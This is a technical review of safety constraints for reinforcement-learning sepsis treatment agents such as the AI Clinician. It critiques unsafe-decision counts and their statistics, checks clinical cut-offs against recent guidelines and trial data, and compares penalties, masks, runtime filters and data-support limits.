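At each at-risk decision point, the researchers compared the clinicians' recorded decision with the AI Clinician's recommendation. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern. This is a strength of the study, since the result does not depend on one particular cut-off.

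The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent also lost 30 points whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the unsafe scenarios. It still gained or lost points according to survival at 90 days. They chose 30 by trial and error, as a penalty just large enough to change the policy. The penalty discourages unsafe decisions but doesn't rule them out. After retraining, the agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that the original agent would have left untreated.

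| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of all 984,269 points | Fall relative to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6% |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% relative fall in unsafe decisions. In absolute terms, the rate dropped from 2.2% to 1.9%, or 26 fewer per 10,000 decisions. The original agent, which had no safety penalty, accounted for more than half of that drop. Adding the penalty removed another 1,150 unsafe decisions, about 6% of those the original agent made. However, the absolute percentages make every decision-maker look safer than they were, because at most points the patient was not at risk. Among the roughly 158,000 points where the patient was at risk, unsafe decisions fell from about 14% to 12%.

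The clinicians' total may also contain an error. Their four counts add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total. One decision can belong to two scenarios, but A and C can share at most 356 decisions, so at least 644 others would have to be overdoses of both treatments at once to explain the difference. That is possible, but a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like an addition error. With a total of 22,489, the reductions would be 11% and 16%, which would favour the agents slightly more.

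A more serious problem is that the agent retrained for safety still recommended almost no treatment at 41% or more of the points where MAP was below 55 (scenario A). The retrained agent had a lower rate of unsafe decisions than clinicians in every scenario, so it made fewer than the clinicians' 6,859 in B, C and D together. At least 12,070 of its 18,929 unsafe decisions must therefore belong to A.

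This figure is hard to reconcile with the claim of enhanced safety. The retrained agent is unfit for use if leaving pressure below 55 untreated is usually as dangerous as the label implies. If most of these decisions were harmless, however, making fewer of them is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The researchers also made their counts on the training data. The retrained agent was therefore tested on the same records it had learned the penalties from, and it could do worse on new patients. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, kept their 2,160 test patients out of training.

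### What the significance test assumes

To decide whether the agent and the clinicians really differed in a scenario, Festor and colleagues used a z-test:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_{\text{AI}}-\hat p_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\dfrac{2}{N}}}$$

N is the number of decision points at risk, the first two rates are the shares of unsafe decisions by the agent and by clinicians, and p̂ is the average of those rates. The published definition of p̂ has a misprint that includes the clinicians' rate twice. A value of z beyond ±1.96 counts as significant.

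With this many decision points, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. A gap of 0.8 percentage points is enough in A, but C has only 661 decision points, so the gap there must be about 5.4 percentage points. The result in C is therefore inconclusive, and the agent may still have been safer than clinicians there.

The formula is meant for two independent groups, such as the patients of two different hospitals. In this study, both decisions concern the same patient at the same moment. McNemar's test, the usual choice for such pairs, uses only the points where the two disagree. If the clinician alone was unsafe at *b* points and the agent alone at *c* points, the statistic is

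$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent had made 330 unsafe decisions in C and the clinicians 356. The formula for independent groups gives a z of about 1.4 in magnitude, which is not significant. But if the two disagreed at only 46 points, with only the clinician unsafe at 36 and only the agent unsafe at 10, McNemar's test gives a z of 3.8, which is significant. The researchers may therefore have missed a real difference by ignoring the pairs.

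Repeated decisions on one patient have the opposite effect and probably matter more. Someone whose MAP stays below 55 for ten hours contributes ten decision points, and a doctor who tolerates the low pressure at nine o'clock will often still tolerate it at ten. These ten points contain much less information than ten separate patients would. A standard correction divides the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

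where *m* is the number of points per patient and ρ the correlation between them. If *m* were 10 and ρ were 0.5, the 29,089 points in A would be worth about 5,300 independent ones.

The agent's decisions are even less independent, because it always makes the same recommendation in a given state. One bad entry in its table could therefore produce hundreds of unsafe decisions, and retraining could remove them all by changing that entry. A better analysis would repeatedly draw random samples of whole patients, recalculate the difference for each sample, and measure how much it varies. Festor and colleagues used resampling for their policy's estimated value but not for these counts.

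### Why clinicians left low pressure untreated

Clinicians made the unsafe choice at more than half of the points in A. Either intensive care at this hospital was often negligent, or clinicians had good reasons for many of these decisions.

Festor and colleagues looked for these reasons by using a separate model for each scenario to predict, from the patient's features, whether the clinician's decision would be unsafe. They calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to be less ill. They had lower organ-failure scores and lactate, had received less fluid, and were less often sedated. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise relatively well. False readings could also contribute to this pattern, since a nurse who sees a MAP of 50 in an alert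 patient may check the sensor before anyone starts a drug.

End-of-life care is unlikely to explain most of scenario A. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the dying patients left in the data inflated the clinicians' count and interfered with the agent's learning. But such patients usually have failing organs and high lactate, whereas the model linked untreated low blood pressure to less organ failure and lower lactate.

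Dying patients who go untreated would also distort training, because their deaths make withholding treatment look worse than it is. Relatively well patients who go untreated and survive would distort it the other way, by making withholding look harmless even for sicker patients whom the agent places in the same state. If relatively well patients make up most of scenario A, this second distortion could explain why the retrained agent still left so much low pressure untreated.

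The same uncertainty affects the comparison between clinicians and the agent. A doctor may leave a MAP of 54 untreated because the patient is alert, has warm hands and is passing urine normally, but that decision counts as unsafe. The agent lacks some of this information, and if it recommends a vasopressor, its decision counts as safe, although the patient would get a drug they may not need. Unnecessary vasopressors are one of Jia and colleagues' six hazards, but the four scenarios can detect them only at very high doses in patients with high blood pressure. The retrained agent's extra low-dose recommendations could therefore have made this hazard worse without affecting the count.

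Festor and colleagues accept that clinicians probably made some of the labelled decisions knowingly, but argue that, after their exclusions, underdosing and overdosing should mainly reflect time pressure, limited resources and other factors missing from the data. Their own feature analysis fits that explanation poorly in scenario A. Busy staff may well attend to their sickest patients first, which would also leave the less ill untreated, but the analysis can't distinguish such neglect from a sensible decision to wait.

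Breaking down the unsafe decisions by severity of illness would be more informative, because the total gives them all equal weight. If the agent withheld treatment from the same relatively well patients as the clinicians did, the remaining 41% might be mostly harmless. If it withheld treatment from sicker patients, its policy could be more dangerous despite the lower total.

The researchers did not examine whether patients fared worse after decisions labelled unsafe, because it is difficult to judge one policy from data recorded under another. Simply comparing deaths would have been misleading. If doctors mainly leave low blood pressure untreated in less ill patients, these patients will tend to survive, and the unsafe decision could appear beneficial.

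### Brain injury and central venous pressure

In scenario B, unsafe decisions by clinicians were more common in patients with higher organ-failure scores and higher urine output. Festor and colleagues suggest that very ill patients may have needed a high dose at first and then stayed on it by mistake. The excessive blood pressure could also have increased urine output. Depending on when in the time step each value was recorded, a nurse may have been about to lower the dose.

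However, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the brain's arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to push enough blood through them. Some patients with traumatic brain injury also need a high blood pressure target. A constraint based on B would penalise the correct treatment for both groups. Developers could exempt these patients if the software has their diagnosis when it makes the recommendation.

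Scenarios C and D depend on CVP, which the researchers call a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the circulation but the closest one in their data. CVP is a static measurement, and the 2021 guideline already suggested that doctors should not rely on static measurements alone to guide fluid treatment (Guideline Central, *Mar 2026 SCCM/ESICM Sepsis Guideline Spotlight*, 2026). It favoured dynamic measures, which show how the circulation responds to, for example, a small amount of extra fluid. A low CVP in scenario C therefore doesn't establish that the patient needs fluid.

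Measuring CVP also requires a catheter in a central vein. Only 38% of the patients in the trial by Peake and colleagues had one during the first 24 hours. A hospital that used C or D as a live safety check early in septic shock would have no CVP reading for most patients.

The label in D still has better support than the one in A, because D requires two signs besides CVP. These patients have adequate blood pressure and have already retained more than ten litres, so there is little reason to give them another quarter of a litre an hour. The feature analysis also suggests a plausible mistake, since clinicians were more likely to give the excessive fluid when patients passed little urine. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common response that may be harmful and may not improve blood flow to the kidneys. The database cannot prove that any particular decision was wrong, but error would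 explain this pattern well.

### Hazards outside the four scenarios

Festor and colleagues concede that their choice of scenarios may seem arbitrary, but reply that they started from a clear principle (too much or too little of each drug), that expert clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds, and that the available data limited what they could measure. They also name hazards that a fully developed system should cover, such as giving a large dose of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure. Others involve patients who already have excess fluid in their lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Because the method is iterative, developers can add such scenarios later.

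Fluid in the lungs is an urgent addition, since Peake and colleagues found it eight times as common in the group that received more fluid. These patients had received a median of 1.5 litres before they entered the trial and 2.2 litres in the next 24 hours. Few of them can have come near the ten-litre balance that D requires, so an agent could satisfy D and still cause this harm. Peake and colleagues warn that staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may therefore have reported lung fluid more often in the group with more fluid, but this bias would have to be very strong to explain an eightfold difference.

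The four scenarios also leave out sudden changes in vasopressor dose, although Jia worked on both studies. Each scenario covers a single decision, so an agent could avoid all four while its recommended dose jumped from zero to 0.6 µg/kg/min and back. A safety argument for the AI Clinician would need to test for both the four scenarios and sudden dose changes, and neither team reports doing so on the same agent.

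### The cut-offs against the 2026 guideline and ARISE FLUIDS

The researchers chose their cut-offs before the current sepsis guideline appeared. The 2026 edition has 129 statements, 46 of them new. The additions include blood pressure targets for older adults and the removal of fluid after resuscitation, according to *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), one of the two societies behind the guideline.

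CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* lists a lower target for older adults (60 to 65 mm Hg) among the key changes, and this affects scenario A. A cut-off of 55 mm Hg still marks pressure that is clearly too low at any age, but raising it to 65 to cover more undertreated patients would now label acceptable decisions in older patients as unsafe. This would affect many people, since 57% of the patients in the trial by Peake and colleagues were 65 or older. An age-dependent cut-off would fit the guideline better than a single number.

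Scenario D is harder to match to current advice. A patient with ten litres of excess fluid may need treatment to remove some of it, but none of the AI Clinician's 25 actions does this. The least it can recommend is giving no fluid, which Scenario D counts as safe. The count therefore cannot detect a failure to remove fluid, and retraining cannot correct that failure without a new set of actions.

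The guideline gives no precise number to compare with most of the cut-offs. Where it rates the certainty of its evidence as very low, this may mean that no study or reliable data exist, as Windsor points out in *Hot off the presses* (2026). Agreement with the guideline would therefore only modestly support a cut-off such as 0.65 µg/kg/min.

ARISE FLUIDS, the trial by Peake and colleagues, gives stronger evidence but on a narrower question. It enrolled patients whose lactate was above 2 mmol per litre and whose MAP was below 65, or systolic pressure (the peak in each heartbeat) below 90, after at least one litre of fluid. The early-vasopressor group could still get small doses of fluid if needed. The other group got up to another litre within an hour, and a vasopressor once doctors judged the patient had enough fluid. Over 24 hours, 86.5% of the early-vasopressor group and 67.6% of the other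 group received a vasopressor.

The similar outcomes support accepting either fluid or a vasopressor as treatment, as scenario A does. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* summarises the guideline's advice as fluids before vasopressors, but the trial gives little reason to label emphasising vasopressors over fluids unsafe in patients who have already had a litre of fluid. The trial cannot show how dangerous it is to give neither, because doctors treated both groups actively. It also cannot show at what MAP treatment becomes necessary, because doctors chose each patient's MAP target themselves.

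The trial also helps in judging the retrained agent's shift towards low-dose vasopressors. By day 90, 79 of 481 patients (16.4%) in the early-vasopressor group had died, compared with 69 of 479 (14.4%) in the other group. The relative risk of death was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54), so the data are compatible with anything from a 15% lower risk of death under early vasopressors to a 54% higher one. Because the trial showed no sign of benefit and could not rule out substantial harm, it does not support counting every added vasopressor as a gain in safety.

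The trial offers some indirect reassurance about scenario B in ordinary practice. Peake and colleagues recorded only one adverse event from high blood pressure in the early-vasopressor group, and it caused no symptoms. Doctors who adjust the dose at the bedside seem able to avoid serious overdosing, at least in the first day. The same would need to be shown for an agent that advises at fixed intervals.

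### Agents that copy end-of-life care

Festor and colleagues worried that patients at the end of life had distorted the AI Clinician's training. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) is a later audit that looked for this kind of distortion in other agents. It uses the term "toxic mimicry" for an agent copying harmful patterns from the records, such as the withdrawal of treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. Withdrawal is often right for the patient in the record, but it is harmful when the agent recommends it for an equally ill patient whom doctors are still trying to save.

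The Counterfactual Clinical Audit tests an agent by changing a patient's measurements and comparing how its recommendation responds with the response expected from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. It was applied, using MIMIC-III, to two agents based on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The Medical Decision Transformer lowered its vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate usually means the patient is getting worse. The other agent, whose training included several protections against misleading patterns in the data, responded in the expected direction.

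Comfort care may explain the first agent's behaviour. Lactate is often very high shortly before death, when doctors may have stopped the drugs, so an agent that imitates them can learn to associate high lactate with low doses. The audit's evidence for the wrong response is stronger than its evidence for this cause. Researchers could test the explanation by removing all comfort-care patients from the training data and checking whether the response disappears.

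Doctors adjust vasopressors mainly to blood pressure, so it is also debatable how much the dose should increase when lactate rises. If blood pressure remains normal, leaving the dose unchanged may be reasonable, but reducing it is much harder to defend. The ARISE FLUIDS protocol, for instance, listed lactate among the signs that could warrant more treatment in either group.

An agent trained on survival, like the AI Clinician, has some protection against this form of copying, because deaths that follow withdrawal lower its reward. But it can still learn from patients who were relatively well that low pressure needs no treatment. Ren and Liao's approach could test for this directly by lowering a patient's MAP from 60 to 50, keeping the other measurements plausible, and checking whether the AI Clinician recommends more treatment. A count of unsafe scenarios can miss this kind of error because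 it compares different patients rather than changing one patient's condition.

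## Ways to constrain the agent, and what each guarantees

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a reward penalty for unsafe decisions, but it still withheld treatment from many patients with very low blood pressure. Such a penalty is one of five ways developers can limit what an agent recommends. These methods act at different moments and give hospitals very different degrees of certainty.

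| Mechanism | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | During training | Nothing about any single decision |
| Constrained decision process | During training | An average cost within a budget, if the model of the patients is right |
| Action masking | Before the agent chooses | No forbidden dose in any state, as far as the state describes the patient |
| Runtime filter | After the agent chooses | No forbidden dose on the doctor's screen, if the measurements are right |
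| Data-support limit | During training | Doses for which the records hold enough evidence, whether safe or not |

### What a 30-point penalty buys

In the retrained AI Clinician, a patient's whole course of treatment earns

$$R=\pm 100-30\,n$$

The first term is plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, and *n* is the number of unsafe decisions along the way. The agent therefore trades safety against survival at a fixed price. An action that leads to survival with probability *p* has an expected reward of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is 200*p* − 100. One percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so the penalty is worth 15 percentage points. (This ignores discounting, which would raise the figure slightly.)

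Suppose the agent's estimated survival rate is 70% on a safe dose and 86% on an unsafe one, which makes the safe dose worth 40 points and the unsafe dose worth 72. The penalty lowers the unsafe dose's value to 42 points, which is still higher than 40, so the agent recommends the unsafe dose anyway.

A real advantage of 16 percentage points from one dose would be extraordinary in intensive care, but the agent acts on estimates, which can be wrong by that much when data are scarce. The AI Clinician's developers kept transitions that appeared as few as five times in the data. With only five patients, one more survivor raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, enough to cancel the penalty, so the penalty gives the least protection where there are the fewest records.

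Raising the penalty, however, can make the agent rank a death above a survival. At 250 points, a survivor with one unsafe decision scores −150, while a patient who dies without one scores −100. Even at 30 points, this happens after seven unsafe decisions (100 − 210 = −110). Jia and colleagues' penalty on sudden dose changes gives no firmer guarantee, because it is also just one term that others can outweigh.

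### Patients with different pressures in one state

The AI Clinician defines its states by more than blood pressure, so a patient with a MAP of 52 can share a state, and therefore a recommendation, with one at 63. A rule for patients below 55 then can't be translated exactly into a rule about states. If the developers forbid withholding treatment in that state, the restriction also applies to the patient at 63, but if they allow it, the system may recommend no treatment for the patient at 52.

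Grouping patients into shared states also dilutes a penalty, because the agent learns the average reward of each action in each state. If 20% of the untreated patients in a state had a MAP below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment there is 6 points instead of 30. An expected gain of only 3 percentage points in survival outweighs that. This may be one reason so much low blood pressure remained untreated after Festor and colleagues retrained the agent.

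Developers could split the clusters at the cut-offs so that each state lies on one side of every cut-off. But the four unsafe scenarios use three cut-offs for MAP, two for central venous pressure and one for fluid balance, which makes 24 combinations of ranges. Splitting 750 states that finely would leave many with hardly any patients. The alternative is to check the rule outside the agent, against the patient's actual blood pressure.

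### A budget for unsafe decisions

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of an RL problem, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which the developers keep separate from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

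The cost *c* might be 1 for each unsafe decision and 0 otherwise, and κ is the budget. A common way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty of adjustable size λ:

1. Train the agent with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost.
2. Estimate the average cost of the resulting policy.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under.
4. Repeat until both settle.

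Festor and colleagues found their 30-point penalty by trial and error. With a budget, the developers state how much unsafe treatment they will tolerate, and the algorithm finds the penalty. Asking a doctor for that limit is more honest than asking for a penalty, but someone still has to set it. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) consider the need to set thresholds in advance the major limitation of constrained decision processes. For example, Jia and colleagues' requirement that dose changes be close to clinician practice needed a number before it could be included in the formula.

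The budget also applies to the average across patients. Ignoring discounting, an agent can meet a budget of one unsafe decision per patient by making one for every patient, or by making ten for one patient in ten and none for the rest.

In practice, the agent may miss its limits by a wide margin. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) trained an agent with an adjustable penalty of this kind and four constraints based on the 2021 sepsis guideline. They used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark derived from MIMIC-III. Over five training runs, the agent's violation rate was 22.88%, the lowest of all the methods they compared.

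### Removing forbidden doses before the agent chooses

Action masking takes the forbidden doses off the list. The agent picks the highest-valued action from those that remain:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A_{\text{ok}}(s)}Q(s,a)$$

Here A_ok(s) is the set of permitted actions in state *s*. The same restriction belongs in training, where the value of an action depends on the best action at the next step:

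$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{ok}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

If the developers apply the mask only after training, the agent may choose a dose now because it expects to give another dose four hours later that the mask will forbid.

In scenario A, untreated low blood pressure, the limit of 20 mL of fluid an hour is 80 mL per four-hour step. If every patient in a state has a MAP below 55, the mask removes two of the 2018 AI Clinician's 25 dose pairs: no vasopressor with no fluid, and no vasopressor with the lowest fluid level (1 to 50 mL). The next fluid level, 50 to 180 mL, straddles the limit. The software would display that level's median dose, so the developers can decide whether to remove its no-vasopressor pair by checking whether the median is above 80 mL.

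A mask has the advantage of being easy to check. A short program can go through all 18,750 combinations of the AI Clinician's states and actions and confirm that the agent never recommends a forbidden one. This check doesn't require an estimate of survival or a model of how patients respond. It does require each state to lie entirely on one side of the cut-off, which the AI Clinician's clusters don't guarantee.

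### Blocking or correcting the recommendation

A runtime filter avoids the problem of shared states because it checks the finished recommendation against the patient's own measurements. With a cut-off of 55, it can constrain the recommendation for the patient at 52 without affecting the one for the patient at 63.

Robotics engineers have worked out the theory of such monitors in detail. Machin and colleagues (2014) divide a system's possible states into safe, warning and catastrophic. Warning states form a margin around the catastrophic ones, and the monitor has to intervene there, before the system reaches a catastrophic state. It can use inhibition, which blocks an action, or a safety action, which makes the system act to return to a safe state. In a treatment recommender, inhibition would mean showing the doctor no dose, and a safety action would mean showing a corrected one.

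Inhibition works when doing nothing is safe. If the agent proposes a very high vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, the filter can simply withhold it. But if the agent proposes no treatment for a patient with a MAP of 50, withholding that advice leaves the patient exactly as untreated as before, unless the doctor acts. The filter would have to correct the recommendation, and a common rule is to choose the nearest permitted action:

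$$a'=\arg\min_{b\in A_{\text{ok}}(x)}\lVert b-a\rVert$$

where *a* is the agent's choice and *x* stands for the patient's measurements. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, by Cai, Zhang and Wang, describes a general method built on this kind of projection, with no demonstrated clinical use. One component learns to collect reward while a separate guardian keeps the actions within the rules.

For undertreatment, the nearest permitted action can be useless. The smallest dose that satisfies the constraint for scenario A is 21 mL of fluid an hour, which is too little to restore a patient's circulation. The people who write the rule therefore have to specify the replacement action themselves, which amounts to prescribing treatment.

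Zhang and Mi added a filter as the second stage of their method. It reduced violations from 22.88% to 0.41%, a fall of 98.2% (their abstract gives 97.2%). This is the clearest evidence that a filter can enforce constraints that training only encourages the agent to follow. However, the filter changed about 21% of the agent's decisions, so its replacement doses need clinical validation as much as the agent's own. The 78.4% survival rate that Zhang and Mi report is for the agent without the filter.

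Machin and colleagues also assume that the monitor and its sensors are free of faults, and leave engineers to ensure this through duplicate equipment and testing. Hospital data are less dependable. Jia and colleagues' list of causes includes corrupted values, mixed-up units and another patient's test results. A filter that receives the same wrong blood pressure as the agent will approve the same wrong dose, so it adds little protection against these causes unless it has a second source of data.

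### Limits on the patient's body

All the rules so far restrict doses, which the software can check with certainty because they are its own output. Developers can also set limits on the patient's physiology, such as a minimum oxygen saturation or a maximum lactate. These limits are closer to what doctors care about, but the software can only predict whether a recommendation will satisfy them, because they depend on what happens after the dose.

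The agent also cannot fully control oxygen saturation, which depends on the lungs and the ventilator as well as on fluid. If the agent chooses only fluids and vasopressors, there may be no dose that keeps saturation above the limit.

A further difficulty is that patients can deteriorate between two decisions. An agent that checks lactate every four hours could find it acceptable each time and miss a dangerous peak in between. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, deal with this by tightening the limit at each decision. In simplified form, their condition is

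$$g(x_k)+L\,d(x_k,\Delta t)\le 0$$

The function *g* measures how far the patient is beyond the limit (in the experiment, lactate minus 8.5 mmol per litre). *d* is a cautious estimate of how much the patient's condition could change in the time Δt before the next decision, and *L* converts that change into units of *g*. For example, if lactate could rise by 1.5 before the next decision, the agent has to keep it at or below 7.0 now. The agent also chooses when to make the next decision, so it can return sooner to a patient near the limit, where there is less room for a margin.

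Developers must divide the total chance of failure among the decisions. If they accept a 5% risk that a patient ever crosses the limit, and allow eight decisions, the theory requires each check to hold with a probability of about 99.7%.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with eight decisions per patient and 500 simulated courses of treatment for each method. With adaptive timing, 100% of the courses counted as safe, compared with 0.6% when the same algorithm made its decisions at equal intervals. Two algorithms with adaptive timing but no constraint reached only 25.8% and 3.2%, so adaptive timing alone was not enough.

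The contrast is striking, but we can infer little from it about safety in a hospital. The main simulator imitates a single representative patient. The experiments use one constant margin instead of calculating it for each situation, as in the theory. The safety score counts only the period after a critical time, so it could miss an early breach. The lactate limit of 8.5 is also very lenient. Peake and colleagues admitted patients to their trial with a lactate above 2, so someone who counts as safe throughout the experiment may still be in severe shock.

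### Staying where the records are informative

A data-support limit addresses a different danger, which is that the agent's estimates may be wrong because clinicians rarely did what it proposes. The AI Clinician's cut-off of five occurrences was a crude version. Satija and colleagues used a more gradual one. Their method extends Safe Policy Iteration with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), an earlier technique for improving on an existing policy without straying far from it where data are scarce:

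$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\lvert\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\rvert\le\epsilon$$

Here π_b is the clinicians' policy, π is the new one, and *e* is a bound on the error in the estimates for an action, which is large when there are few records. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a common dose has an error of 0.05. The agent may move all the probability from that dose to another with the same error, because 0.05 + 0.05 does not exceed 0.1. If the other dose is rare and has an error of 0.95, the agent may move only 10 percentage points.

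The method also requires the new policy to do at least as well as clinicians on each objective. The two objectives in the sepsis experiment were survival, scored at plus or minus 100, and avoiding rare treatments, with a 10-point penalty for any dose seen fewer than ten times in that state. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. An ordinary RL agent trained only for survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states, often at a high dose. The constrained agent, with both objectives weighted equally, recommended one in 93.

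The formal guarantee behind this is loose. The new policy can be worse than the clinicians by at most ε times the largest possible value, divided by 1 − γ. With values up to 100 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 10,000ε points, so an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 100 points, equivalent to 50 percentage points of survival. The guarantee becomes clinically meaningful only when ε is far smaller, and then the agent can barely depart from current practice where data are scarce.

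Deleting rare treatments from the data would be easier, but it worked poorly when Satija and colleagues tried it. When they removed every dose seen fewer than 100 times in its state, the ordinary agent's estimated survival score fell to 11.26, compared with 65.95 for the clinicians. Penalising those doses instead gave 86.75. If we ignore discounting, the three scores correspond to survival rates of about 56%, 83% and 93%, though how far to trust such estimates is a separate question. The agent fell below the clinicians because the training set held at most about 14 records for the average combination of state and dose, so a cut-off of 100 removed all but the most common treatments, including some that patients needed.

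SPIBB restricts the dose at each step, but a series of familiar doses can still bring the patient into a state that rarely appears in the data. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit states and doses together. They train a classifier, the guardian, to recognise combinations of state and dose that lie outside the recorded data. Each such combination has a cost, which the agent must keep within a budget, as in a constrained decision process. Two further budgets cover physiology. Oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour (40 mL an hour for a patient weighing 80 kg).

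The agent learned from 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. It trained in a model of patients built from those records. The model predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians (0 to 1) | Change in vasopressor dose (score) | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 4.34 | 6.32% |
| Physiological limits only | 0.00004 | 50.5 | none given |
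| Data-support limit only | 0.571 | 1.24 | 2.32% |
| Both | 0.549 | 4.34 | 1.38% |

According to the learned model, the agent with physiological limits but no guardian kept oxygen and urine output above their limits more often than clinicians did. But it almost never agreed with clinicians, and its vasopressor doses changed about twelve times as much as theirs. It had found doses for which the model predicted good physiology, in regions where the model had no patient data. Physiological limits are therefore unsafe without another limit that keeps the agent to treatments the data support.

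Yan and colleagues prove that the guarded agent will probably stay within the recorded data for a set number of steps. They state that this guarantee is probabilistic, unlike that of a filter that intervenes in real time. The proof has two weaknesses. It applies to a polynomial classifier, but the experiments used a simpler approximation. The printed formula for the number of records needed also appears to have a square in the wrong place. With 99% confidence and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives only 16 records, while Hoeffding's inequality, which is normally used for such problems, gives about 23,000. The database has enough records to meet the larger figure, though repeated records of one patient are not independent.

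A more basic limitation is that a common treatment decision can still be unsafe. Clinicians withheld treatment at a MAP below 55 so often that no limit based on data support would stop the agent from recommending the same.

### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, by Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), starts from the view that past records cannot reveal the best treatment but may reveal which ones to avoid. A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. To find such states, the researchers trained a network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. The resulting value Q_D, with its sign reversed, is the lowest probability of death that a patient can still have after a given treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose that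 treatment:

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The rule is elegant but hard to apply to a treatment recommender. Software that always recommends the same treatment in a given state chooses it with 100% probability, which the rule allows only if the risk of death is zero. For very ill patients, the rule may allow no policy at all. If each of 25 treatments offers a 3% chance of survival, the maximum permitted probabilities add up to only 75%, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 100%.

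In practice, Fatemi and colleagues used Q_D to raise a red flag at thresholds that correspond to a 25% risk of death and a 75% chance of recovery. Among patients who died, the system flagged more than 12% of treatments 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, so at those rates roughly one flag in three would be for a patient who recovered.

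The researchers warn that doctors should never use the flags alone to decide whether to treat someone. A false dead-end flag could lead doctors to withhold treatment and so cause the death it predicts. Their definition of death also includes patients whose life support had been disconnected or who had asked for treatment to stop, so some apparent dead-ends may reflect a decision to let the patient die.

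Later work uses a milder form of the idea. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, cite it to explain why no policy can be expected to reach zero mortality, and train an agent that recommends doses but is penalized for dangerous states.

### Hard limits or soft ones

Masks and filters set hard limits, while penalties and budgets set soft ones. The argument for hard limits is that they are certain and easy to check. A hospital can read the rule and test that the software follows it for any combination of measurements. With a penalty, the hospital can only count how often the agent broke the rule in some set of patients and assume that future patients will be similar.

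Soft limits leave room for exceptions, such as the patients with brain injuries who need a high blood pressure. A hard cut-off treats MAPs of 54 and 56 as completely different, although no doctor would. Fang and colleagues add that simply capping a dose ignores how much each patient can tolerate. Hard limits also share the weakness of the 21 mL correction, since banning one dose doesn't identify which of the others is right.

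These objections carry less weight for a recommender than for a machine that acts by itself, because the doctor can still order a dose that a hard limit stops the software from recommending. If the software withholds a very high vasopressor dose from the rare patient who needs it, the doctor loses only a piece of advice. For overdoses, a hard limit with inhibition therefore seems clearly the better choice.

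A hard rule against undertreatment is different because it has to recommend an active drug, and it would do so for many patients whose doctors have a reason to wait. Staff who reject such advice several times a day may soon stop reading it. An alert about low blood pressure that leaves the dose to the doctor would control the hazard with fewer drawbacks, but only if the doctor responds.

### When constraints conflict

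Two reasonable rules can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted dose. Scenario C classifies withholding fluid as unsafe when MAP and central venous pressure are both very low. If developers add a rule that forbids giving fluid to patients with fluid in their lungs, the agent may neither give nor withhold fluid when a patient meets the conditions of both rules.

Other conflicts are less obvious. Under Yan and colleagues' minimum for urine output, an agent has a reason to give more fluid to a patient who passes little urine. Festor and colleagues identified this response as a likely mistake behind the excess fluid in scenario D. A developer who combined the two sets of constraints would be asking the agent to give the same patient both more and less fluid.

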